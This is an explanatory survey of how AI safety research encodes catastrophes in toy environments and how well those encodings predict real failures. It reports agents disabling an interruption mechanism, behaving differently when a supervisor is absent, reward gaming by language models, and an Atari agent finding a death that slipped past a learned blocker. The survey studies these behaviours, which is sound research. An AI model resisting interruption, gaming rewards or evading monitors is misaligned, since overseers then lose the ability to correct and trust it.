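# How well catastrophes defined in toy environments predict failures in deployment

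## What a toy catastrophe is, and what it would mean for it to predict anything

Research on AI safety often uses toy environments, which are small games or simulations whose rules and scoring the researcher controls. One example is Pong, the early video game in which two paddles bat a ball across a screen. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defined a catastrophe in Pong as the computer player's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. In the ordinary game a paddle can stay there without penalty, and the researchers chose this outcome only because it was a simple example of something to avoid. They then tested whether a program could learn to win without its paddle ever entering that zone.

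Outside the laboratory, "catastrophe" usually means a harm so grave that people will not accept a single instance of it, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Researchers study toy catastrophes hoping to learn about real ones like this. A toy test might predict which failures to expect, which of two systems is safer, or how often failures will happen. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

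### A catastrophe as a list of forbidden moves

Like most work on programs that learn by trial and error, the Pong experiment treats the game as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description with five parts:

- The states are the possible situations. In Pong, a state records where the paddles and the ball are and which way the ball is moving.
- The actions are the moves open to the agent, the program that does the choosing: up, down or stay.
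- The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state alone and not on how the game got there.
- The reward function attaches a number to each action in each state, for instance +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one.
- The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

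The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, observes the rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase the discounted total reward.

A stipulated catastrophe is an outcome that researchers declare catastrophic for the sake of an experiment, whether or not it harms anyone. In this notation, it is a fixed set C of state-action pairs. For example, C includes moving down when the paddle is just above the zone, but not moving up from the same position. The experimenter counts the steps in the record of play whose pair is in C, then divides by the total number of steps or complete games to get a failure rate. The reward in ordinary Pong does not depend on C, so an agent that plays only for points has no reason to stay out of the zone.

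Some harms fit this form better than others. Saunders and colleagues considered only catastrophes that they call locally avoidable, meaning that a different action at the last moment can still avert the outcome. Losing a point in Pong often doesn't qualify, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. They define a catastrophic action more generally as one that a human overseer "deems unacceptable under any circumstances". The researchers could specify C for the game before anyone played, but in a real task the overseer would have to judge what belongs in C case by case.

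An agent that learns from its errors has to make some, and in a toy environment they do no harm. An agent can die millions of times while learning an Atari game. Trials in software are also quick. When Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran the same navigation tests on a physical robot and in a simulated copy of the room, the tests took 40.5 hours on the robot and less than a minute in simulation. And because C is fixed, two people counting catastrophes in the same record will get the same number, which is rarely true of harm in the world.

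Small environments also give the experimenter control. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of tests on grids of at most ten cells by ten, partly because a simple setting limits the other possible explanations for a result. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) rewrites those grids as text and uses them to study reward hacking in language models. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective instead of doing the intended task. Most known cases were discovered after the fact, in large commercial models that outside researchers cannot retrain. In a grid, a researcher can provoke the behaviour on demand, apply a remedy, and check whether the remedy removed the failure or only hid it.

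### A score that carries over, and a method that carries over

People who cite toy experiments tend to conflate two claims. One is that a system's test score predicts how that same system will fail in deployment, meaning use on real tasks with real users, equipment or data. The other is that a safety method that works in the toy environment will work on other systems elsewhere. Kadian and colleagues distinguish between them. They ask whether test results in simulation match test results in reality, and they point out that this doesn't commit them to a view about where to train the robot.

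The claim about scores and the claim about methods can each be true without the other. If a new safeguard does nothing in an accurate simulator and then does nothing on the real machine, the score predicted the outcome correctly even though the method was worthless. If a safeguard halves the number of failures wherever people install it, but the number of failures in the toy environment is unrelated to the number anywhere else, the method carries over even though the score doesn't. Supporting the claim about scores requires measuring the same systems in the toy environment and in deployment, while supporting the claim about methods requires comparing systems with and without the method in several different environments.

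The Pong experiment provides evidence almost entirely about methods. No one plans to deploy a Pong player, so there is no deployment for its score to predict. The researchers hoped to use the blocker elsewhere. It is a classifier that inspects each proposed action and replaces the ones it judges catastrophic. But they extrapolated that the version they built would require an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex games.

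Leike and colleagues make a more modest argument for toy tests. They treat their grids as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in something so simple is unlikely to behave well in a complicated setting where mistakes matter. They write that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there isn't one.

This is sensible only if whatever caused the failure in the grid is also present in deployment, and sometimes the grid itself is part of the cause. Çağatan and Zhao told their models the grid, the agent's symbol and the permitted moves, but not the goal. In a game where the intended task is to complete laps of a circuit, one version of Qwen3-235B averaged about −9 on the hidden measure of good behaviour without being told the goal, and about 22 when told to complete laps. The missing instruction therefore explains some of the original failure, but not all of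 it, since a sibling model that reasons at length before it acts averaged about 48 without the instruction.

A passing score can also mislead. In another of the grids, one cell may shut the agent down, and the test checks that the agent does not go out of its way to disable the mechanism. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown cell for an item to collect and walked straight into it. A model with that misunderstanding gets the same score as one that accepts being switched off, but there is little reason to expect the two to behave alike elsewhere.

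### Predictive validity

Psychologists have long dealt with this sort of problem because they build tests for things nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, borrows their term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The shutdown cell is a small failure of construct validity, because the score was high even though the trait was missing. Predictive validity is narrower and matters most here. It is the degree to which a test result forecasts a later outcome that the test was meant to stand for. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines it as whether the score predicts performance in real-world deployment.

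Predictive validity takes little work to establish when the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will later meet, because the error rate on the test is then an ordinary statistical estimate of the later error rate. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that researchers need little explicit theory of measurement in this case. Toy environments are far from meeting this condition. Screens of Pong are not a sample of street scenes, so running more games gives a more precise estimate of the error rate in Pong but no estimate of the error rate on the street. In practice, linking toy test scores to failures in deployment requires scoring several systems on the test, watching them in use, and comparing the results.

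Few people have done this for safety tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 such benchmarks, reports that their results have not been checked against data on real incidents. The benchmarks may still be right, but their predictive validity is mostly unknown.

### Kind, ranking and rate

A comparison of test and deployment can succeed or fail in three respects, and each needs its own measure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a study of OpenAI's own chat models, uses three similar measures to grade forecasts made before a model's release.

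**Kind** means which types of failure occur. The natural measure is coverage, the share of failure types seen in deployment that the test had included. If ten types turn up and the test had six of them, coverage is 60%. Williams and colleagues use a coarser measure, whether audits after release found any important type of misbehaviour missing from the list they had frozen beforehand. Any coverage figure is provisional, because nobody has a full list of the ways a deployed system can fail, and each newly found type that the test lacked lowers the figure. A stipulated catastrophe is especially vulnerable to such omissions, because an agent can do something dreadful outside the set C and still get a perfect safety score.

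**Ranking** is which system fails less. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Put the systems in order by their test results and again by their results in deployment, take for each system the difference d between its two positions, and, if there are no ties among n systems,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. A developer often wants only the ranking, because they are deciding which of two versions to release.

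**Rate** is how often failures happen. The forecast's error is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller, so overestimates and underestimates count equally. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the same study, gives the example of a true rate of 10 in 100,000, where a forecast of either 15 or 6.67 in 100,000 is off by a factor of 1.5.

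The factor can't be used when one of the rates is zero, which matters because zero is the result researchers hope for in toy experiments. Williams and colleagues use a standard correction, Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K failures in N trials into a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). With no failures, the rate is about 1 in 2,000 after 1,000 trials and about 1 in 200,000 after 100,000. An experiment with no failures therefore still gives a forecast, but the forecast depends entirely on the number of trials.

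Robotics researchers who compare simulated results with real ones use two further measures. One is a standard statistic, Pearson's correlation, r, which measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each system is plotted with its test result x on one axis and its real result y on the other:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, find two faults in relying on it alone. It penalises a simulator that puts every system in the right order if the relation happens to be curved. It also swings widely when the systems are all about equally good, because small accidents of measurement then decide where the line goes. Spearman's ρ cures the first fault and keeps a version of the second, since it treats a mix-up between two nearly equal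 systems as no less serious than a mix-up between a good system and a terrible one.

Their remedy is the mean maximum rank violation. For every pair of systems that the simulation puts in the wrong order, take the gap between their real results; for pairs in the right order, take zero. Then find the largest of these numbers for each system and average over the systems:

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality disagree about the order of i and j, and 0 otherwise

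MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

R stands for the real result and N for the number of systems. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and lower is better.

### Four systems that a simulator ranks perfectly

A simulator can score perfectly on ρ, r and mean maximum rank violation while underestimating every failure rate by a factor of ten. For example, four systems might fail in 1, 2, 4 and 8% of simulated trials and in 10, 20, 40 and 80% of real ones. The order is the same in both, so ρ is 1 and the mean maximum rank violation is 0. Each real rate is ten times the simulated one, so the points lie on a straight line and r is also 1.

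The table compares this case with two others, in which the real rates are 10%, 11%, 40% and 80% and the simulator ranks one pair in the wrong order.

| Case | Simulated failure rates (%) | Real failure rates (%) | Spearman ρ | Pearson r | MMRV | Largest miss in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order correct | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10× |
| Two similar systems swapped | 2, 1, 4, 8 | 10, 11, 40, 80 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 11× |
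| Two very different systems swapped | 1, 2, 8, 4 | 10, 11, 40, 80 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 20× |

Spearman's ρ is the same for both swaps, but the mean maximum rank violation is forty times larger for the swap that would lead someone to choose a system that fails 80% of the time over one that fails 40% of the time.

Despite the tenfold error, someone using the simulation to pick one of the four systems in the first row will pick the right one. But the error matters if the decision is whether each system meets a safety limit of 5%. Three of them would be approved based on the simulation, though all four fail far more often than that in reality. The error would be easy to correct if the factor were known to be ten for every system. But learning the factor requires observing real failures, and it can't always be ten, because a system that failed in 12% of simulated trials would have to fail in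 120% of real ones.

Across 60 forecasts by Williams and colleagues, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but one type of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

Good forecasts of failure rates would also rank systems correctly, but only when the forecasts are far enough apart. If each forecast may be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the order of two systems is certain only when one forecast is more than 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) times the other, because the higher forecast could be too high and the lower one too low.

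All of these calculations require real failure rates. For robots in a scanned room, researchers can measure those rates by running the robot in that room. For the paddle in Pong, no such rates exist, because the marked zone does not correspond to any outcome outside the game. To measure that test's predictive validity, researchers would first have to say which real harm the zone stands for and defend the choice.

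## How games, gridworlds and simulators encode catastrophe

A list of forbidden moves, like the one for Pong, is about the simplest way to define a catastrophe in an experiment. Other researchers have used a learned penalty, a score the agent never receives, a measure of how much the agent changes its surroundings, or a budget for unsafe steps. The choice affects what a test could predict because it determines which failures the experiment can detect, and some encodings permit events that others forbid.

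### A learned penalty for coming close

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied agents that repeat catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. The agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the total future reward of each action and learn from a store of past experience. As an agent learns to avoid catastrophes, examples of them drop out of the store. Its estimates for those situations then drift until it makes the old mistake again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it drops out of the store along with the example.

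In a game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill moves left or right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and falls off if it goes past the top. A deep Q-network quickly learns to turn back before it falls. With further training, it settles on always moving right, so it falls off.

The remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a state s will soon lead to a catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the program labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that game as safe, and the fear model trains on both. The agent then adjusts its estimates towards

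r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, Q the estimated future reward, and λ a number that sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

In the Atari games, the program counts every lost life as a catastrophe, such as when a car hits the chicken in Freeway, so no person has to detect one. The method assumes that a catastrophe is easy to recognise once it has happened, and that a good player rarely needs to go near one. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the best policy under a penalty scaled by λ gives up at most λε in average reward. With their Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and an ε of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With their Adventure Seeker setting of λ = 40, it could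 be 0.4, so the guarantee is weak for any task where performing well requires going close to danger.

When a catastrophe is encoded as a penalty, an agent may still cause it if doing so earns enough reward. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, agents penalized by a fear model scored more points than agents without one but had catastrophes at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have found a way to trade lives for points.

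### A score that the agent never receives

Leike and colleagues used two scores in their gridworlds. The agent learns from the visible reward, R, while the designers judge it by a performance function, R*, which it never receives. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. They call it a robustness problem if the functions are identical and the difficulty comes from the agent's circumstances.

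They trained two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. The first four rows of the table are specification problems and the rest are robustness problems.

| Kind of failure | How the grid represents it | What A2C and Rainbow did |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting interruption | One cell may halt the agent; a button disables that cell | A2C learned to press the button; Rainbow did not |
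| Side effects | The short route pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good | Both disregarded whether the push was reversible |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent |
| Reward gaming | A boat earns points by going back and forth over one arrow; a bucket over the agent's head makes every tomato plant look watered | Both exploited both loopholes |
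| Self-modification | Whisky gives 5 points and then makes most moves random | Rainbow drank it; a variant with a different learning rule did not |
| Distributional shift | After training, the bridge across a lava lake moves by one cell | Both did badly, sometimes running straight into the lava |
| Adversaries | A friend, a foe or chance decides which of two boxes holds the prize | A2C did well against all three; Rainbow did poorly against the foe |
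| Safe exploration | Entering the water destroys the robot | Both learned the route, after entering the water more than 100 times |

The performance function is a short set of numerical rules. In the side-effects grid, it subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the grids, calculates the totals. Pushing the box into the corner earns a visible reward of 45 and a hidden performance score of 35, while the careful detour earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises the visible reward will therefore push the box into the corner to gain two points.

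DeepMind (2017) called these results unsurprising, since nobody had designed the two agents for such problems. In the specification grids, a competent learner is almost bound to fail because its reward leaves out part of what the designers wanted, so failure there is poor evidence about which algorithm is safer. Even the difference between the agents on the interruption button was only four points, and it depended on whether Rainbow learned from the move it intended or the move the interruption forced on it.

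The grids give better evidence about which kinds of failure to expect, because later researchers have used them to test very different systems. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models on the visible reward of four grids. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 points of visible reward in the boat race and close to none on the hidden score. This happened because they went back and forth over one arrow, as A2C and Rainbow had. In the absent-supervisor grid, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed a similar failure. Training worked well on the lava grid, where the two scores coincide.

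In the water grid, the smaller language models mistook the water for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake. Each step subtracts a point and entering the water ends the game, so entering it early scored better than a long, unsuccessful search. Designers have to choose the penalty for a catastrophe as well as define it.

One exploit from 2017 reappeared in a kind of system that the gridworlds' designers had not tested. This gives some support for using gridworlds to predict kinds of failure, though both results come from gridworlds. Leike and colleagues also had a real-world parallel for the absent supervisor environment in the diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

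### Penalising change instead of listing harms

A designer can't list every object that a robot should leave alone. Side-effect penalties are meant to make such a list unnecessary by reducing the agent's reward according to how much it changes the world beyond what its task requires.

The measurement needs a baseline. One option is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues point out that this baseline works badly when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, because the agent may avoid its task, or finish it and then undo the benefit to return the world to the baseline. Another option is the starting state, with a penalty for making it hard to return to.

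Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks at the options that the agent has destroyed. For every possible state x, let reach(x) be close to 1 if the agent can get there quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty is the average over all x of

max(0, reach from the baseline to x − reach from the present state to x).

Suppose a world has 100 states and pushing a box into a corner makes 60 of them permanently unreachable. Ignoring travel time, the penalty is 0.6, and a push that the agent can reverse carries no penalty.

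Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i it compares how well the agent could still pursue that goal after action a with how well it could after doing nothing, and averages the sizes of the differences:

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

Because the difference counts in both directions, the agent also pays for gaining abilities that it did not need.

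Neither penalty requires anyone to specify that vases matter, but someone still has to choose the baseline and the states or goals to compare. Neither protects a vase that is missing from the description of the world. Both also assume that lost or gained options are a fair stand-in for harm. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to the related rule that every mistake must be reversible, because it also rules out good irreversible actions, such as boiling an egg.

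The side-effects grid is also a limited test of a general penalty, because its designers decided in advance that only the position of the box counted. Success there shows that such a penalty can prevent one listed side effect, but it is much weaker evidence about side effects that nobody thought of.

### A budget for unsafe steps

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning keeps safety out of the reward altogether. If task and safety share a single reward, Ray and colleagues argue, a designer has to guess how many points an accident should cost. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing, and the designer can't check which before training. They recommend a separate cost signal with a limit:

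maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, d is the budget, and E is the average over episodes, which are complete runs of the task. Critics reply that a badly written cost function is as dangerous as a badly written reward, so the constraint only moves the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that people can supply examples of unacceptable behaviour as well as good behaviour, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" stays relevant when the task changes.

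OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding marked areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The simulator records a 1 for each step on which the robot does something forbidden and a 0 otherwise. The experiments set a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time on forbidden behaviour and still count as safe.

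The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. The table shows how much unsafe behaviour each rule would allow over 10,000 episodes, where U is the number of unsafe steps in one episode. Researchers have also used versions of the second and third rules, but the limits in those rows are only illustrations.

| Rule | In symbols | Allowed in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average budget | E[U] ≤ 25 | 250,000 unsafe steps, however they fall |
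| Budget for the worst tenth of episodes | average of U in the worst 10% ≤ 25 | 250,000 if every episode has 25, but not 250 in every tenth episode |
| Limit on the chance of any unsafe step | P(U ≥ 1) ≤ 0.01 | 100 episodes, each with any number of unsafe steps |
| Never | P(U ≥ 1) = 0 | None |

The "never" rule is the average budget with d set to 0. Costs are never negative, so a clean episode can't offset a bad one, and the average is zero only if every episode is clean. Any budget above zero permits some unsafe steps. Cutting d from 25 to 1 would still allow 10,000 of them.

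The appropriate rule depends on the harm. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a much faster successor to Safety Gym, contrasts cars, which can't be perfectly safe among unpredictable pedestrians, with nuclear reactors, which have no margin for error. But its main comparison uses a budget of 25 for every task. A budget suits frequent, minor harms. If an unsafe step represents a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, a system that nobody would accept can pass these benchmarks.

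Some recent work is stricter. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims at hard constraints and reports a safety probability for each method, but its results table can mark a method as best on reward with a safety probability as low as 50%. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering the agent's actions can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training without hurting performance.

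### Whether rankings survive a new task

Someone choosing a safe-learning method from these benchmarks needs the ranking to hold elsewhere, and in an early case it did not. Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation in 2017. The method calculates each update to respect the budget, and they found that it enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods, which raise a penalty while the agent is over budget and lower it afterwards. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the reverse in Safety Gym. On a scale where an agent that ignores safety scores 1, constrained policy optimisation exceeded the budget by 0.59 and the two Lagrangian methods by about 0.02. The two results are not fully comparable, because the 2017 version also used a learned failure predictor that the later one omitted.

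In the newest large comparison, Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The levels usually differ in one thing, such as the gap between hazards on a path or the number of feet a six-legged robot must keep off the ground. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each method ended within budget. PPO, a common training algorithm that ignores cost, is included for reference.

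| Method | How it treats cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a penalty quickly as cost changes | 100 | 50 | 88 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Raises a penalty while over budget | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward | 88 | 38 | 25 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each update to keep cost down | 75 | 88 | 88 |
| CRPO | Switches to reducing cost when over budget | 75 | 62 | 38 |
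| P3O | Increases a penalty after violations | 62 | 75 | 75 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 38 | 25 | 12 |
| PPO | Ignores it | 25 | 12 | 0 |

The rank correlation among the seven safe methods, with ties given their average rank, is 0.16 between levels 1 and 2, 0.54 between levels 1 and 3, and 0.85 between levels 2 and 3. These figures are rough, because there are only eight tasks and a method just over budget counts the same as one far over it. Still, rankings on the easiest level poorly predicted rankings on the next level, even with the same simulator and tasks. Results also varied by type of task. FOCOPS earned the most reward on several navigation tasks but did worst on several walking tasks.

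Settings unrelated to safety can also change the ranking of methods. On a task where a robot pushes a block, reducing one general training parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Chance also affects the ranking. Tomilin and colleagues found that three training runs per method, the number Ray and colleagues used for each task in Safety Gym, were too few to settle the ranking on their easiest level. P3O had the best final reward within budget on more combinations of task and level than any other method, but on nearly every easy task where the researchers compared it with three other methods, it had the most violations during training, which would matter a great deal for a robot learning among people.

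One broad result held in both the 2019 and 2026 simulators. PPO-Lagrangian usually kept to its cost budget but gave up a lot of reward to do so, while agents trained without regard to cost usually went far over. Large differences between methods seem to persist across simulators better than small ones. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian on a matching task in their own simulator and in Safety-Gymnasium, the modern version of Safety Gym, but testing one method can't show whether a ranking of methods holds.

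*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) makes a bigger change by replacing robot tasks with nine industrial planning problems, including power-station scheduling, fuel blending and stock control. Existing methods could handle some of the problems, but others exposed what the paper calls fundamental limitations. None of these comparisons involves a physical machine or a working factory, so they test whether a ranking holds from one simulation to another. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to hold in deployment.

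### Five simplifications that the encodings share

In almost all of this work, the researchers decide in advance which events count as harmful. Safety Gym rearranges its objects at the start of every episode so that an agent can't memorise a safe route, but the kinds of object to avoid stay the same. Side-effect penalties rely least on defining the harm in advance. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the experimenters still define what is dangerous, but the agent isn't told and has to work it out from experience.

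The program that keeps score can also detect the event from the current state. A simulator has the exact position of every pillar, so it registers every collision. In the absent-supervisor and tomato grids, the scorer has information that is hidden from the agent. Tomilin and colleagues made the agent's task harder by replacing precise measurements with camera images. No method then learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three the agents found it harder to stay within budget.

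Harm is also usually immediate, with the penalty applied on the step when the event happens. Intrinsic fear also covers the moves shortly before the event. In a pole-balancing game, a fear model that covered only the last five moves sometimes warned too late for the agent to recover, so Lipton and colleagues extended it to 20. The planning problems of Ramanujam and colleagues have longer delays, since goods ordered today arrive several periods later and a power station built now must meet future demand. But their simulators often correct an impossible decision and penalize it, instead of simulating the overload or overflow it would cause.

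Safety Gym counts every violation equally, so touching a vase is as bad as hitting a moving object. Several later benchmarks weight violations by severity. In one of the CRAX walking tasks, the weight grows with the square of how far a foot intrudes into a hazard, so stepping into the centre counts 100 times as much as stepping a tenth of the way in. The task still adds these weights together, so 100 of the smaller intrusions use as much of the safety budget as one step into the centre. Treating them as equivalent may make no sense for grave harms.

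Finally, in all of these benchmarks the designer decides that the event is bad, so nobody disputes it. Ray and colleagues suggest learning cost functions from human judgements, which would introduce any disagreements the judges have about harm.

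## A blocker trained on simple catastrophes, and what happens when they become harder to recognise

Learning a definition of harm from human judgements takes human time, and Saunders and colleagues measured how much in their Pong experiment. At each step, a person looked at the screen and the agent's proposed move before the move took effect. If it was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe move and the agent received a penalty. The computer recorded every situation, every proposed move and whether the person had stepped in.

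Two of the researchers did this work in a slowed-down version of each game. After about four and a half hours, they used the record to train the blocker, a neural network that classifies images of the screen. The blocker then took over for the 12 to 24 hours the agent needed to learn the game at normal speed.

The blocker gives each proposed move a score and blocks the move if the score exceeds a threshold. Letting a catastrophe through is worse than blocking a harmless move, so the researchers started with a very low threshold and raised it only until the agent could learn.

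### Catastrophes that one move can avert

The researchers stipulated one catastrophe for each of three Atari games:

- In Pong, the paddle enters the forbidden zone.
- In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens, the agent shoots the barriers that protect it.
- In Road Runner, where a bird flees from a coyote, the bird loses a life on the first level.

All three are locally avoidable, so the overseer only had to notice that a catastrophe was imminent and know one move that would avert it, which didn't require skill at the game. The restriction also helped the blocker, because the warning signs were on the screen just before the event. Driving involves some catastrophes that are locally avoidable and others that aren't. A driver can often brake for a pedestrian, but one who has entered an icy bend too fast may have no safe action left. Saunders and colleagues expected blocking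 to be more useful for locally avoidable catastrophes, and their results provide little evidence about the others.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Penalties alone worked less well than the blocker. The researchers also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn by playing, yet the catastrophes never stopped. The cause in Pong appears to be the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. A trained agent under the blocker still attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. The attempts continued when the researchers switched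 off only the agent's random choice of actions, but stopped when they also switched off further learning.

### A new player and a new way to die

The best evidence that a blocker can work beyond its original setting comes from Pong. Saunders and colleagues trained the blocker on the play of one agent and then used it on others, including agents with a different design and one with a different learning algorithm. They also tried it on an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

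This shows that a blocker can still work after the agent it was trained on is replaced, but not that it can recognise a new kind of harm, since the forbidden zone looks the same whichever agent is playing.

Road Runner was harder because deaths there vary more and the agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment. Doing so lets it repeat part of the first level, which yields more points than the second. An early blocker kept the death rate very low for most of training, apart from a few brief spikes, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers would have recorded a success if they had stopped the test a little earlier. The rate rose because the agent had discovered a way of dying that looked unlike anything in the blocker's training examples.

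They then checked the 20,000 training frames and found mistakes in their labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting these and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Most of the early blocker's failures therefore came from human labelling errors that were quick to fix. But the improved rate still amounts to about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

A blocker's failure rate also depends on the agent's behaviour, which changes as the agent learns. The failure rate at one stage of training may therefore poorly predict the rate at the next, even in the same game.

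### Why a safer agent makes the blocker costlier to train

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time, C, with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes that the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must go through for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

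0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The cost was this low because a beginner at Pong blunders into the zone all the time. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the human time would have been

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days.

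That is 110 days of nonstop work, or more than 330 eight-hour days, to teach a very simple concept. The careful agent causes fewer catastrophes, but the blocker still needs as many examples, so the person spends nearly all their time approving safe moves.

This is a serious problem outside games, where people would want to add a blocker to a system that is already fairly safe. If a harm occurs once in a million actions and 120 examples are enough, collecting them would take about three years by the same calculation. The harm may also be hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores many rooms and can fall off ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge, and a person would have to watch for at least a year.

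Suggested remedies include using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, and calling the person only when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. The second would save the person a great deal of time, but it requires a program that never mistakes a new danger for a familiar situation.

### Judging accidents that never happened

People can also judge hypothetical accidents. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced a method that generates examples of possible behaviour for a user to evaluate, and tested it on simple two-dimensional tasks. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried the method in a three-dimensional game, with paid contractors judging the behaviour.

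The agent has to collect three apples in an arena. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In another, two red blocks stand on the floor and the distance between them sets the agent's reward, so the agent can corrupt its reward by touching the blocks.

The training had two stages before the agent entered the arena:

1. Contractors explored the arena while trying to avoid danger. A neural network learned from the recordings to predict what the agent would see after any series of moves, which made it a rough simulator.
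2. The simulator produced short videos of behaviour that had never taken place, and a contractor drew a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was. A second network learned to predict these curves. The researchers then generated videos that this network rated especially high or low, so that the contractor could correct its mistakes.

In the arena, the agent used the simulator to compare 128 possible sequences of moves, followed the first half of the best one, and planned again.

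The second stage lowers ρ in the labour formula without anyone having to wait for an accident. It took 10 hours of human time, compared with 160 hours, shared among 20 contractors, for the safe exploration in the first stage.

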